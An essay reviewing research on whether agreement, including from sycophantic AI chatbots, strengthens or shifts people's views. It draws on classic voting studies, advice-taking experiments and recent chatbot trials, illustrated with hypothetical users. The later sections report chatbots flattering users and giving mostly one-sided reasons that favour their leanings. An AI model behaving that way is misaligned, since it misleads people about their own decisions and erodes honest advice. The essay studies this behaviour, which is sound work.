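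Joan may also be less able to discount agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everyone. *Attitudinal Ambivalence and Openness to Persuasion* (Zemborain and Johar, 2007) proposes that people with ambivalent attitudes accept influence without checking how reliable its source is. In the paper's first experiment, highly ambivalent participants forming an impression of a political candidate did not distinguish between a more reliable source and a less reliable one. If that carries over to chatbots, warning users about sycophancy would help Joan least.

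### Reinforced, activated and converted

The first large attempt to compare the two effects came long before these experiments. In *The People's Choice*, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed a panel of voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Interviewers returned to the same people six times, so the researchers could see who changed their minds and when.

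Lazarsfeld and his colleagues sorted the campaign's effects into three main kinds and gave each a chapter, such as *The Reinforcement Effect*. *Reinforcement* meant that voters kept the choice they already had. *Activation* meant that undecided voters came to support the party their background predicted, based on their economic position, religion and whether they lived in town or country. *Conversion* meant that voters ended up against the party their background predicted. The table compares voting intentions in May and October.

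| In May | In October | Share of voters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported a party | Supported the same party | 53% | Reinforcement |
| Undecided | Supported the party their background predicted | 14% | Activation |
| Undecided, or supported the party their background predicted | Supported the other party | 8% | Conversion |
| Supported a party | Undecided | 6% | Partial conversion |
| Supported a party against their background | Supported the party their background predicted | 3% | Return to type |
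| Undecided | Undecided | 16% | None |

One Protestant shopkeeper from the countryside was a typical case of activation. For months he couldn't choose. He thought Roosevelt had been a good president, but he kept reading a newspaper that backed Willkie, and by September he was a Willkie voter. The researchers thought the campaign had shown him reasons for a choice he was already inclined to make. A chatbot does something similar when it agrees with Ruth.

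Reinforcement often worked by settling doubts. A young salesman who supported Willkie admitted that Roosevelt's policies had been right in their day, and his wife disagreed with him about politics. He turned to the business press and concluded that Roosevelt had achieved less than he had thought. The researchers believed that without such reassurance he might have drifted away from the Republicans. They wrote that most people want and need to hear that they are right.

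In May, 36% of the panel was undecided, and by October 56% of that group had picked a side. Only 17% of those who began with a party had left it. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the campaign, because an approaching election pushes undecided people to choose regardless of what they read or hear. About half of those undecided in May made up their minds once they knew who the candidates were, so many of them had lacked information.

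The 53% is no better as a measure of confirmation, because it includes all voters who kept their choice, whether or not they became surer of it. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues called it a maximum, since some loyal voters needed no reinforcement. They also thought that their rough index of people's backgrounds had overstated how common conversion was and understated how common activation was.

Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, attacked the research tradition that grew out of such studies for defining influence too narrowly, as short-term changes in individual opinions. By that definition, a campaign that keeps half the electorate from changing their minds has not influenced them. The original researchers had recognized this problem. They argued that if one party had controlled nearly all political communication, as had happened in parts of Europe, only its most committed opponents would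 have held out. The effect of reinforcement may therefore be visible only when the reinforcement stops. *Reassessing the People's Choice* (2016) returned to voting data from the period, partly to recover lessons that later scholars had overlooked, and notes that people often cite the classics without reading them.

Modern field experiments have the comparison groups that the Erie County study lacked. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* reports that campaigns can persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't rely on party labels to decide. It finds little persuasion in general elections, where early effects fade before election day. This fits the idea that people without a firm starting point are easier to move. The fading also suggests that a shift measured minutes after a conversation could be gone by the time Ruth has to decide.

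Joan also has modern counterparts. The political science site Good Authority discusses *The Persuadable Voter*, in which Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields describe how candidates use "wedge issues" to win over the other party's supporters. At the 2004 Democratic convention, for example, Ronald Reagan's son spoke in favour of stem cell research, which many Republicans supported. Such a candidate agrees with one of a voter's views to pull them away from another. The voters most open to this may be loyal to a party but still have mixed feelings.

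Chatbots differ from the 1940 campaign in who receives agreement. In Erie County, the people with the firmest views read and heard the most about the election, and about two thirds of steady party supporters came across more of their own side's material than the other side's. The people the campaign could have swayed most easily followed it least, so few hesitant voters received much agreement, however large its effect on them might have been. A chatbot answers Ruth as readily as Colin, so activation could be much more common among its users than among those voters.

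### Where the predictions part

The table applies each account to a chatbot that tells the user they are right to quit. None of the researchers was studying chatbots, so its entries extend their ideas. The amplification row assumes that the reply makes Joan more certain without removing her mixed feelings.

| | Weakly held view (Ruth) | Ambivalent view (Joan) | Strongly held view (Colin) |
|---|---|---|---|
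| Crystallization | Any gain in certainty makes her harder to talk round | Any gain in certainty makes her harder to talk round | Any gain in certainty makes him harder still to talk round |
| Self-validation | Small shift, because she has few reasons to validate | Large shift towards the side the chatbot backs | Small gain in certainty, because he already trusts his reasons |
| Amplification | Harder to talk round | Easier for the next speaker to move, in either direction | Harder still to talk round |
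| Activation and reinforcement | Settles on the choice she was leaning towards | May settle either way | Keeps a view that might otherwise have weakened |

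## What happens when another person agrees

None of those theories predicts how large the effect of agreement should be. Research on advice is closer to Ruth and Colin's situation. Since the 1990s, psychologists have asked people a question, shown them someone else's answer, and recorded any change in their original answer and their confidence in it.

### The judge and the adviser

Psychologists call the participant the *judge* and the other person the *adviser*. The judge answers first, often with a confidence rating, then sees the adviser's answer and gives a final one. Most tasks use numerical answers, such as the calories in a food or the distance between two cities, because researchers can then calculate how much the judge's answer changed. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* cites studies of this kind from Australia, Chile, China, France and Germany.

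Suppose Ruth estimates that her savings would last 200 days, an adviser says 230, and she changes her answer to 209. She has moved 9 of the 30 days towards the adviser, so she gave the advice a weight of 30%, which is the field's usual measure. If the adviser had also said 200, she would have kept her answer, and the weight would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. When two people nearly agree, the weight often comes out as zero, as if the person advised had ignored the adviser.

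Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, suspected that judges used such advice in another way. In the first of six experiments, 27 students each estimated 60 air distances between pairs of European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an estimate supposedly made by an adviser who had ranked seventh out of 100 people in an earlier study, but a computer had produced it by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%.

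When the advice was closest to their own estimates, students kept those estimates about 80% of the time. But they became more confident, by about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale according to the fitted curve. The gain shrank as the advice moved further from their estimates, and beyond a distance of 35–40% it was indistinguishable from zero. Experiments with calories and the dates of historical events gave much the same pattern.

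The adviser's reputation mattered too. When the researchers said the adviser had ranked 78th out of 100, confidence rose less, and in one experiment it rose only slightly however close the advice was.

Agreement confirmed these judges without shifting them, as Bayes' rule predicts when two people give the same number. An opinion for or against something is different, because a person can always hold it more strongly. In *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996), Baron and colleagues report four studies in which people heard others agree with them. College women's attraction ratings became more extreme after agreement and less extreme after contradiction. Dental patients rated the chair's comfort more extremely when other patients, or the dentist, shared their opinion. In a study of charitable giving, agreement made people more confident of their opinions and led them to donate more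 money.

Baron and colleagues used path analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one variable could be acting through another. The results were consistent with agreement raising confidence, which in turn makes the opinion more extreme. So if Ruth is deciding how good an idea it is to quit, agreement could plausibly shift her opinion as well as confirm it, and the donations suggest that the shift can also affect what she does.

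### Agreement counts for more than disagreement

Kappes and four colleagues (2020) compared the two directly in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*. They showed 31 people photographs of houses and asked whether each was listed for more or less than a stated price. Participants bet between 1 and 60 cents on each answer, so a larger bet indicated greater confidence. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw a partner's supposed answer and bet, and could change their own bet but not their answer. They had met the partner in person, but a computer generated the partner's answers and made about half of them agree with the participant's.

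Participants raised their bets by 7.94 cents on average when their partner agreed and lowered them by 3.57 cents when their partner disagreed. Bets barely changed when the partner's answer stayed hidden. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the drop after disagreement from the change on those hidden trials.

The more an agreeing partner bet, the higher the participant's final bet, with a correlation of 0.27 after allowing for the participant's first bet. When the partner disagreed, the correlation was only 0.05 and could have been due to chance. Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so inattention probably doesn't explain the difference. An earlier version of the experiment with 17 people in London gave the same results.

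Suppose a participant is 60% sure of an answer, and the partner is right 60% of the time. Bayes' rule predicts that disagreement should then change the participant's confidence slightly more than agreement does. Agreement should raise it to 69%, a gain of 9 points, and disagreement should lower it to 50%, a loss of 10.

Participants also seem to have made too much of agreement. They were right only 52% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. If their partners were no better, agreement would justify going from 52% to 54% sure, yet bets rose by about a quarter. (They may not have realised how badly they were doing.)

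The imbalance may depend on commitment. Kappes and colleagues stopped people from changing their answers because earlier work had found stronger confirmation bias in people who had committed themselves. They cite a study that let people reverse their decisions and found no such bias, although its new evidence was visual and didn't come from another person. If commitment is the reason, the imbalance should be greater for Colin, who has decided, than for Ruth, who hasn't.

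*Strategies for integrating disparate social information* also reports that people favour agreement, paying particular attention to others' judgements when these confirm their own. Individuals differed greatly in how they adjusted their judgements, so an average like 7.94 cents may describe few people well.

### How much agreement adds to low and high confidence

It's well established that unsure people give way more easily when others disagree with them. *Confidence Modulates the Conformity Behavior of the Investors* describes several examples, including a mental rotation task in which less confident people were more likely to change their answers after seeing a group's response. These findings concern people who hear that they are wrong, so they don't show that agreement affects Ruth more than Colin. Someone who abandons a weak view under pressure won't necessarily gain much from support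 for it.

Most experiments on agreement don't compare its effect on people who were unsure beforehand with its effect on people who were already confident. Schultze and colleagues recorded participants' confidence before every piece of advice, but used it only to calculate how much confidence changed. A reanalysis of their six experiments, which produced more than 19,000 usable trials from 344 people, could compare how much confidence rose at each starting level when the advice was close to the participant's own estimate.

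Baron and colleagues treated confidence mainly as a result of agreement. They also varied how long people looked at what they were rating, and a longer look presumably leaves people surer of their first impression. They expected exposure time to matter, but agreement made ratings more extreme after both short and long looks. This is weak evidence that starting certainty makes little difference, since exposure time is only a rough substitute for it.

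Kappes and colleagues report a correlation of −0.47 between people's starting confidence and how much they updated. The surer people were, the less they changed, which sounds like an answer. But they don't give separate figures for agreement and disagreement, and other features of the experiment could have produced much of the correlation:

- Someone who had already bet 55 cents could add only 5 more, however reassuring the partner was.
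- People who happen to bet unusually high the first time tend to bet lower the second time anyway.
- The computer set the partner's bet about 10 cents above or below the participant's own, so surer participants also had surer partners.

The hidden trials show how bets at each starting level drift without any advice. Kappes and colleagues have published their behavioural data, so other researchers could subtract that drift to isolate the effect of agreement.

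The closest thing to a direct comparison is a memory test. Yue, Miyoshi and Yue (2021), in *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity*, showed 38 people 45 short animations of a moving skeleton, then asked them 90 times whether a clip had appeared before. Participants answered on a slider from −100 (certainly not) to +100 (certainly), which recorded both their answer and their confidence. They then saw computer-generated ratings, presented one at a time as coming from three teammates, and could move the slider after each. Only about 15% of the first teammate ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's own.

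Most people who started with low confidence became more confident, usually a little with each rating. Those who started with high confidence mostly didn't change. About 13% of the sets of answers ended on the opposite side from where they started. As with the house prices, a rating on the participant's own side raised confidence more than an opposing one lowered it.

So the undecided gained more, at least on the slider. But as with percentage points, there would be a gap even if everyone gave the evidence equal weight. If 0 on the slider means a 50% chance of being right and 100 means certainty, agreement that multiplies everyone's odds by 1.5 moves someone at 20 up 18 points and someone at 80 up only 6. Equal weighting doesn't explain why so many confident people didn't move at all. They may have ignored their teammates, or not bothered to adjust a slider already near its end.

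Nobody in the experiment answered four times without seeing ratings, so some of the rise in confidence might have come from answering repeatedly. Starting confidence also seemed to matter less when the teammates' ratings became steadily more favourable to the participant's side. In those cases, a gentle rise in the ratings increased confidence more than a steep one.

Yue and colleagues also looked at people who were highly confident by the time they saw the last teammate's rating. More than three quarters of those who had been confident from the beginning ignored that rating. People who had become confident as they saw the earlier ratings reacted in more varied ways and were more open to moving again. Selection may partly explain this, because they had already shown that they responded to other people. But the finding suggests that if agreement takes Ruth from 60% to 90%, she may still be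 easier to move than someone who reached 90% alone.

An experiment with moving dots suggests the opposite. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020), participants judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, rated their confidence, saw a second cloud and answered again. The second cloud always drifted the same way as the first, so it confirmed correct answers and contradicted wrong ones.

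This experiment is unusual because the researchers manipulated people's confidence. Increasing the share of dots moving in each direction made people about 2.4 percentage points more confident but no more accurate. Among the 28 people in the first group, those whose confidence rose most also had the largest drop in how often they changed their minds. That makes it more likely that confidence itself caused the effect, rather than some other trait of confident people.

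In another group of 25, the researchers used brain recordings to estimate how strongly people took in the second cloud. After high-confidence answers, people took in confirming evidence more strongly than after low-confidence answers, and barely took in contrary evidence. If opinions work the same way, Colin would absorb more of a chatbot's agreement than Ruth would, and much less of his sister's objections.

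That experiment tested judgments about dots, not opinions, though, and nobody told participants that they were right. The two results may also be compatible. A confident person could fully register someone's agreement and still move very little on a slider, because their rating is already near the maximum.

The confidence of participants in these experiments may also differ from Colin's. They had only recently formed their views of a house price or an animation, and had no plans that depended on those views. Colin has probably thought about leaving for months and told people about it. Even the most confident participants may have had less invested in their answers than Ruth has in her slight lean.

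### From a person to a chatbot

The basic pattern seems to hold for AI advice too. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI symptom checker raised people's confidence when it agreed with them and barely changed it when it disagreed. But a chatbot differs from a human adviser in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect of its agreement.

One difference is that many people consult the same few chatbots. Suppose three friends tell Ruth that she should quit. If their opinions are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, her confidence should rise from 55% to 97%. If all three asked the same chatbot and passed on its answer, their opinions count as only one, and her confidence should rise only to 79%.

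People seem to be poor at allowing for this. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, had judges revise their estimates using other people's opinions. According to Schultze and colleagues, each judge saw three opinions, which the researchers had either drawn at random from earlier participants or picked because they were close to the judge's own estimate. Judges were more accurate with the random opinions but more confident with the ones picked to agree. The main comparison was between the two sets of opinions, so it doesn't show whether agreement reassured unsure judges more easily than sure ones.

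A sycophantic chatbot resembles the second set of opinions, except that it can fit its answer to what Ruth has just written and doesn't need to search for people who agree with her. Asking it again, or asking another chatbot with the same tendency, would give her more agreement but little more evidence.

Ruth may know this about chatbots. Schultze and colleagues presented the adviser's answers as coming from an earlier study, and Kappes and colleagues had each pair make their first judgements in separate cubicles, so participants had good reason to think that the other person hadn't copied them. Under Bayes' rule, a user who expects a chatbot to agree with everyone should discount its agreement and take its disagreement more seriously. The adviser ranked 78th had a weak effect, which suggests that people can discount a poor source. But if they treat chatbots as Kappes's participants treated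 their partners, they'll use disagreement less than agreement.

The advisers in these experiments also gave no reasons for their number, bet or slider position, whereas a chatbot usually explains why the user is right. Schultze and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their results hold when advisers can explain themselves, since judges may then care more about how plausible the explanation is than about how close the advice is to their own view. A good explanation could matter more to Ruth, who has few reasons of her own, than to Colin, who has probably already thought of most of the reasons it gives.

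It's less clear how sure the chatbot should sound to have the most effect. Kappes's participants responded more to agreement when the partner had bet more, which suggests that an emphatic "you're right" would have more effect than a hesitant one. Yue and colleagues found that confidence rose most when the other person was about as sure as the participant. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Kappes's computer kept the partner's bet fairly close to the participant's own. Neither experiment tested extreme enthusiasm from an adviser who gives reasons. If Yue's result holds for chatbots, gushing praise might raise Ruth's confidence less than a reply that sounds only slightly surer than she is.

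## What AI agreement does to people on average

The measured effect of AI agreement depends on what it is compared with. Some researchers have compared an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one, while others have compared it with an ordinary chatbot, a chat about something unrelated, or no chat at all. These different comparisons explain much of the apparent conflict in their results.

### Agreement against disapproval

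Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer of each post, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, and others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to match the forum's verdict.

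In the third experiment, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Those who received agreement felt more in the right than those who received disapproval, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points in the real ones, where the averages were about 5.2 and 4.2. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.49 points in the real ones. Among participants who also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval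 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

These gaps combine the effects of agreement and disapproval. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves at 4.4 in the real conflicts, agreement would account for about 0.8 of the 1.04 points. If they would have rated themselves at 5.0, agreement would account for only about 0.2, and the experiment would mainly have made people doubt themselves. The data don't show which is closer, because participants gave their ratings only after the conversation and no group talked to a neutral chatbot. The researchers left out a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as quiet support.

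Neither the tone of the reply (warm and chatty or machine-like) nor its supposed author made a detectable difference to how right people felt. Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers said an AI had written it, but it changed their judgement about as much. The more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its agreement influenced them.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also compared agreement with disagreement, but they recorded people's confidence beforehand. Each of their 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI symptom checker but actually scripted by the researchers. Half of the recommendations named the participant's own diagnosis and half a different one, and each came with two or three sentences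 of explanation.

Average confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by 0.09 after contradiction. The result was the same with a human-like voice as with a flat, mechanical one.

The average drop in confidence of 0.09 points understates the effect of contradiction. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them, compared with 1.2% of those where it agreed. After a contradiction, people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, while people who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points. These changes nearly cancel when combined, although both groups had on average become less sure of their original diagnosis.

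Röthlingshöfer's team interprets the imbalance as confirmation bias, arguing that someone who simply deferred to the AI would adjust by similar amounts in both directions. But people who follow Bayes' rule could produce the same imbalance if some trust the AI more than others. For example, two participants might each be 60% sure of a diagnosis and give the two alternatives 20% each. One believes the AI is right 82% of the time, and the other believes it is right 43% of the time. Both assume its mistakes are split evenly between the wrong answers.

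| | Trusting participant | Sceptical participant | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 60% | 60% | |
| After agreement | 93% | 69% | +21 points |
| After contradiction | 69%, in the AI's diagnosis | 54%, in the original diagnosis | +2 points |

Agreement seems to have a large effect on confidence and contradiction almost none, even though neither participant is biased. The house-price experiment by Kappes and colleagues is better evidence of a real imbalance between people, because its participants couldn't change their answers.

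People also gave their final diagnosis faster after agreement, taking an average of 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.0 seconds after contradiction. If the same happens with larger decisions, Colin may never call the friend who knows his prospective employer. Some of the 0.96-point rise may not be due to the AI, because nobody in the experiment rated the same diagnosis twice without receiving a recommendation.

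### Political opinions

Separating the effect of agreement from that of disagreement requires a third group. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four AI models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one made them less so. The gaps that Cheng and colleagues measured therefore probably combine the effects of agreement and disagreement.

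The first experiment assigned 1,083 people to a default GPT-4o, a version that validated their views, a version that questioned those views, or a control chat about cats and dogs (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). Before assigning them, the researchers asked how much they supported gun control and how certain they were (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*).

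The chat about pets controls for the possibility that any conversation with an AI makes people more extreme, but not for an effect of putting one's politics into words, which people discussing pets had no reason to do. The default model helps control for that effect because its users did discuss politics. In their summary of these experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or disagreeable sometimes shifted them.

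The main result concerns chatbots that researchers had told to take the user's side. But someone who discusses gun control with an ordinary chatbot may end up with much the same opinion they started with.

Rathje and colleagues also found that the one-sided presentation of facts in sycophantic replies drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation. Ruth may like hearing that her frustration makes sense, but a list of reasons to quit, with none for staying, would make her surer.

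People may also fail to discount such a list because they don't notice the chatbot's habit of agreeing. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person's, which is hard to explain as learning from evidence.

Naveed and Fain found smaller differences between chatbots. They had 200 people discuss three proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. On a test in which users state a view about language research, the version instructed to put accuracy first agreed with the user 55% of the time, the default model 72% and the most sycophantic version 90%. Yet participants changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to.

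| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default model | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale across all four versions, with no significant difference between them. Agreement may have little to do with the rise. Everyone in the study had a chat, so the rise could equally come from a few minutes of thought, new information, or answering the same question twice.

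The default model may already have agreed so often that more agreement made little difference. The study was also small, with roughly 50 users per version. A comparison between two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The threshold was somewhat lower here because everyone discussed three topics, but the study would still usually miss effects of a tenth or a fifth of a standard deviation, which larger experiments have found.

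The accuracy-first version stands out in the last column of the table. Its users had about five times the odds of losing confidence that the default model's users had, although the differences between the versions fall just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. They also moved about a third of a point further towards rejecting the proposals, but some had opposed the proposals from the start, so this was not necessarily a move away from their own opinions. Users of the strongly sycophantic version also lost confidence more often than the default model's users. That may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more agreement always produces more confidence.

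### A sycophantic chatbot that weakened people's leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest the opposite. They compared an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot with having no conversation on a wide range of decisions, which none of these experiments did.

The study's 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30. One was how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and another was how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Many of the decisions affected how much money participants or other people received. After saying which way they leaned, participants made some decisions straight away, some after talking to a default chatbot, and some after talking to a version with one extra instruction, to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The conversations lasted about three minutes and opened with a message telling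 the chatbot which way the person leaned.

The default chatbot was sycophantic. The researchers listed reasons on both sides of each decision and had another AI model record which ones came up. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a reason that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the reasons it raised were supportive. It also agreed with users and flattered them in all 30 decisions.

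Even so, the default chatbot weakened their leanings. Among people who had no chat, the average choices of those who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and the two sides moved by nearly equal amounts. With the extra instruction, the share of supportive reasons rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as among people who had no chat.

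Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two sides apart.

The results for confidence differ from the results for choices. The table shows the effect of each chatbot compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
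|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Distance between the two sides' confidence about which direction was right | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Certainty that one's final choice was best, where no answer was correct | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Size of errors, where one answer was correct | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10, depending on the analysis |

The second row comes closest in these experiments to showing agreement that confirmed people, on average, without shifting them. For most decisions, participants said how sure they were that the right answer was above or below a cut-off, such as giving away $1.50. After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people on each side were surer of the direction they had leaned in, so the two sides were further apart in their confidence. But they made much the same choices as people who had talked to no one.

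The default chatbot also made people more certain, but for a different reason. It left the two sides no further apart about which direction was right (the −0.05 could be chance), so people became more certain of whatever view they ended up with.

The −0.03 for choices combines results from two models that differed. With the extra instruction, GPT-4o still moved the two sides closer together, by 0.12 standard deviations. GPT-5.2 moved them 0.05 further apart, which could be chance. The same one-sentence instruction can therefore affect models differently.

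### Why the leanings weakened

Conlon and Schwardmann think the default chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards an option has probably thought of more reasons for it than against it, so a reason against it is more likely to be new to them and can influence them more than one they have already considered.

A chatbot that favours Ruth's leaning could still weaken it. Suppose it gives her five reasons to quit and three to stay, which is close to the 62% in the experiment. If she had already thought of four of the reasons to quit but only one of the reasons to stay, she gets one new reason to quit and two new reasons to stay. If it had instead given her six reasons to quit, five of them familiar, and two to stay, one of them familiar, she would have got one new reason for each side. That resembles the result for the more sycophantic version.

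The researchers suggest two further reasons. A little flattery can make people more willing to listen to an argument against them. Users may also know that chatbots flatter and discount the praise, as employers discount high marks from a university where everyone gets them. This second suggestion seems to conflict with what Rathje and colleagues found, which is that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, though those chatbots were discussing politics.

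In decisions with a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, the default chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations, which supports the idea that people learned something. It also seemed to narrow the gap between the two sides more where participants had got a question about the task's rules wrong (by 0.36 standard deviations) than where they had understood the rules (by 0.19), although this difference could be chance.

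Conlon and Schwardmann also tested several other explanations:

- *Backlash.* People might have noticed the flattery and reacted against it. In that case, more flattery should have weakened their leanings further, but it weakened them less.
- *Time to think.* A three-minute conversation delays the decision, and the delay alone might have made people reconsider. But the effect was no larger in decisions that people spent longer on, and it varied with what the chatbot said.
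- *Contrast.* The default chatbot might have seemed critical to people who had just used the more sycophantic one. The effect would then have changed as people worked through their ten decisions, and it didn't.
- *Noise.* If people near the end of a scale answer more erratically after a chat, their answers can only move inwards, which looks like a weaker leaning. Noise would not have made answers more accurate, however, and most choices were far from the ends of their scales.

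The last of these does explain part of the result. Three of the 30 decisions offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind had to jump to the other end. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations, which was still far too large to be chance.

The effect was also fairly general, with leanings weakening in 25 of the 30 decisions, although the evidence for any one decision was often weak. There was a hint of chatbots strengthening leanings in only one decision, how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect didn't differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and matters of taste. People who used AI at least once a week moved away from their leanings more than people who used it less, so there was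 no sign that familiarity with chatbots makes people more susceptible to flattery.

### How much people hear from the other side

The findings are more consistent with each other if the reasons in a reply matter more than its friendliness. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supportive reasons was a better predictor of how much leanings weakened than the chatbot's agreeableness, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about political attitudes, as did Batista and Griffiths with their number puzzle.

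In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, across all the decisions and both versions of the chatbot, each additional percentage point of supportive reasons went with about 0.011 standard deviations less weakening of people's leanings. If that relationship continued in a straight line, a chatbot would stop weakening leanings once about 80% of its reasons supported them, and one that gave only supportive reasons would push the two sides apart by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is an extrapolation, and the relationship can't be attributed purely to the chatbot, because people who argue firmly for their side may draw more supportive reasons out of it.

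The experiments in which agreement had clear effects used replies that were largely one-sided. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues scripted recommendations that gave reasons for one diagnosis and didn't discuss the others. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, agreeing replies were less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone who had quarrelled with a friend would have heard less of the friend's side than they already had in mind.

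A default model can be balanced about investments but one-sided about a quarrel. In Cheng's experiment with imagined conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the agreeing replies without being told to agree, though the researchers had picked posts where it sided with the writer. The chatbot that discussed real conflicts was instructed to agree, but it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

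The difference may come from the information the chatbot has. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were deciding how much to put into a shared fund, the chatbot could calculate that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the person who gave it, which was useful whichever way they leaned. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one person's account and can't supply the facts that person left out. On Ruth's question, a chatbot may well have information about notice periods or unemployment benefits that she doesn't, but it has only her word on whether her manager is unreasonable.

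The results also depend on what the researchers measured. People can rate themselves as more in the right without any consequence, so a rating can easily rise with their confidence. Choosing how much to invest means picking an amount, and someone who grows surer that savings are the safer place for their money may still put the same $800 there. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot increased people's confidence but left their choices unchanged.

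This can't be the whole explanation, because the messages in Cheng's experiments changed as well as the ratings, and writing an apology is an action even when the conflict is imagined. Another possible explanation is that people want to hear that they behaved well, but have no similar wish about a stock fund. Conlon and Schwardmann allow for this, saying that agreement could have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-regard is involved. This may also apply to political opinions.

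### Whether people come back for more

How much people like an agreeable chatbot also depends on what it is compared with. Cheng's participants were 13% more willing to return to the adviser that agreed than to the one that disapproved, and they trusted it more. Rathje's participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Taken alone, these results suggest that a company could always win users by making its chatbot more agreeable.

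Comparisons with a default model suggest that people don't prefer a more sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain found that people rated neither of two sycophantic versions significantly above the default, though they rated an accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all three. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

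Default chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model's replies contained more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, this imbalance has grown too slowly to distinguish from no growth. A company therefore has little to gain from making its chatbot more agreeable, and it may lose approval by making it more critical, even where the more critical chatbot is more accurate.

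## What differs between weakly and strongly held views

To test directly whether agreement affects undecided people more than decided ones, researchers would measure how sure people are, randomly assign some of them to a chatbot that agrees with them, and compare its effect on sure and unsure people. A brief search found no experiment that reports this comparison, though one may exist.

Some of the sycophancy experiments couldn't have compared weakly and strongly held views. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings only after the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people beforehand which way they leaned, but not how sure they were.

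Other researchers did record confidence or certainty beforehand, including Rathje and colleagues, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, Naveed and Fain, and Batista and Griffiths. Their main results compare different kinds of reply, averaging over people who began sure and people who began unsure. For example, all five of Batista and Griffiths's predictions about confidence compare types of feedback. A reanalysis could split participants by starting confidence, but some of the groups would be very small. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version of the chatbot, so a split would leave roughly 25 sure and 25 unsure people for each version.

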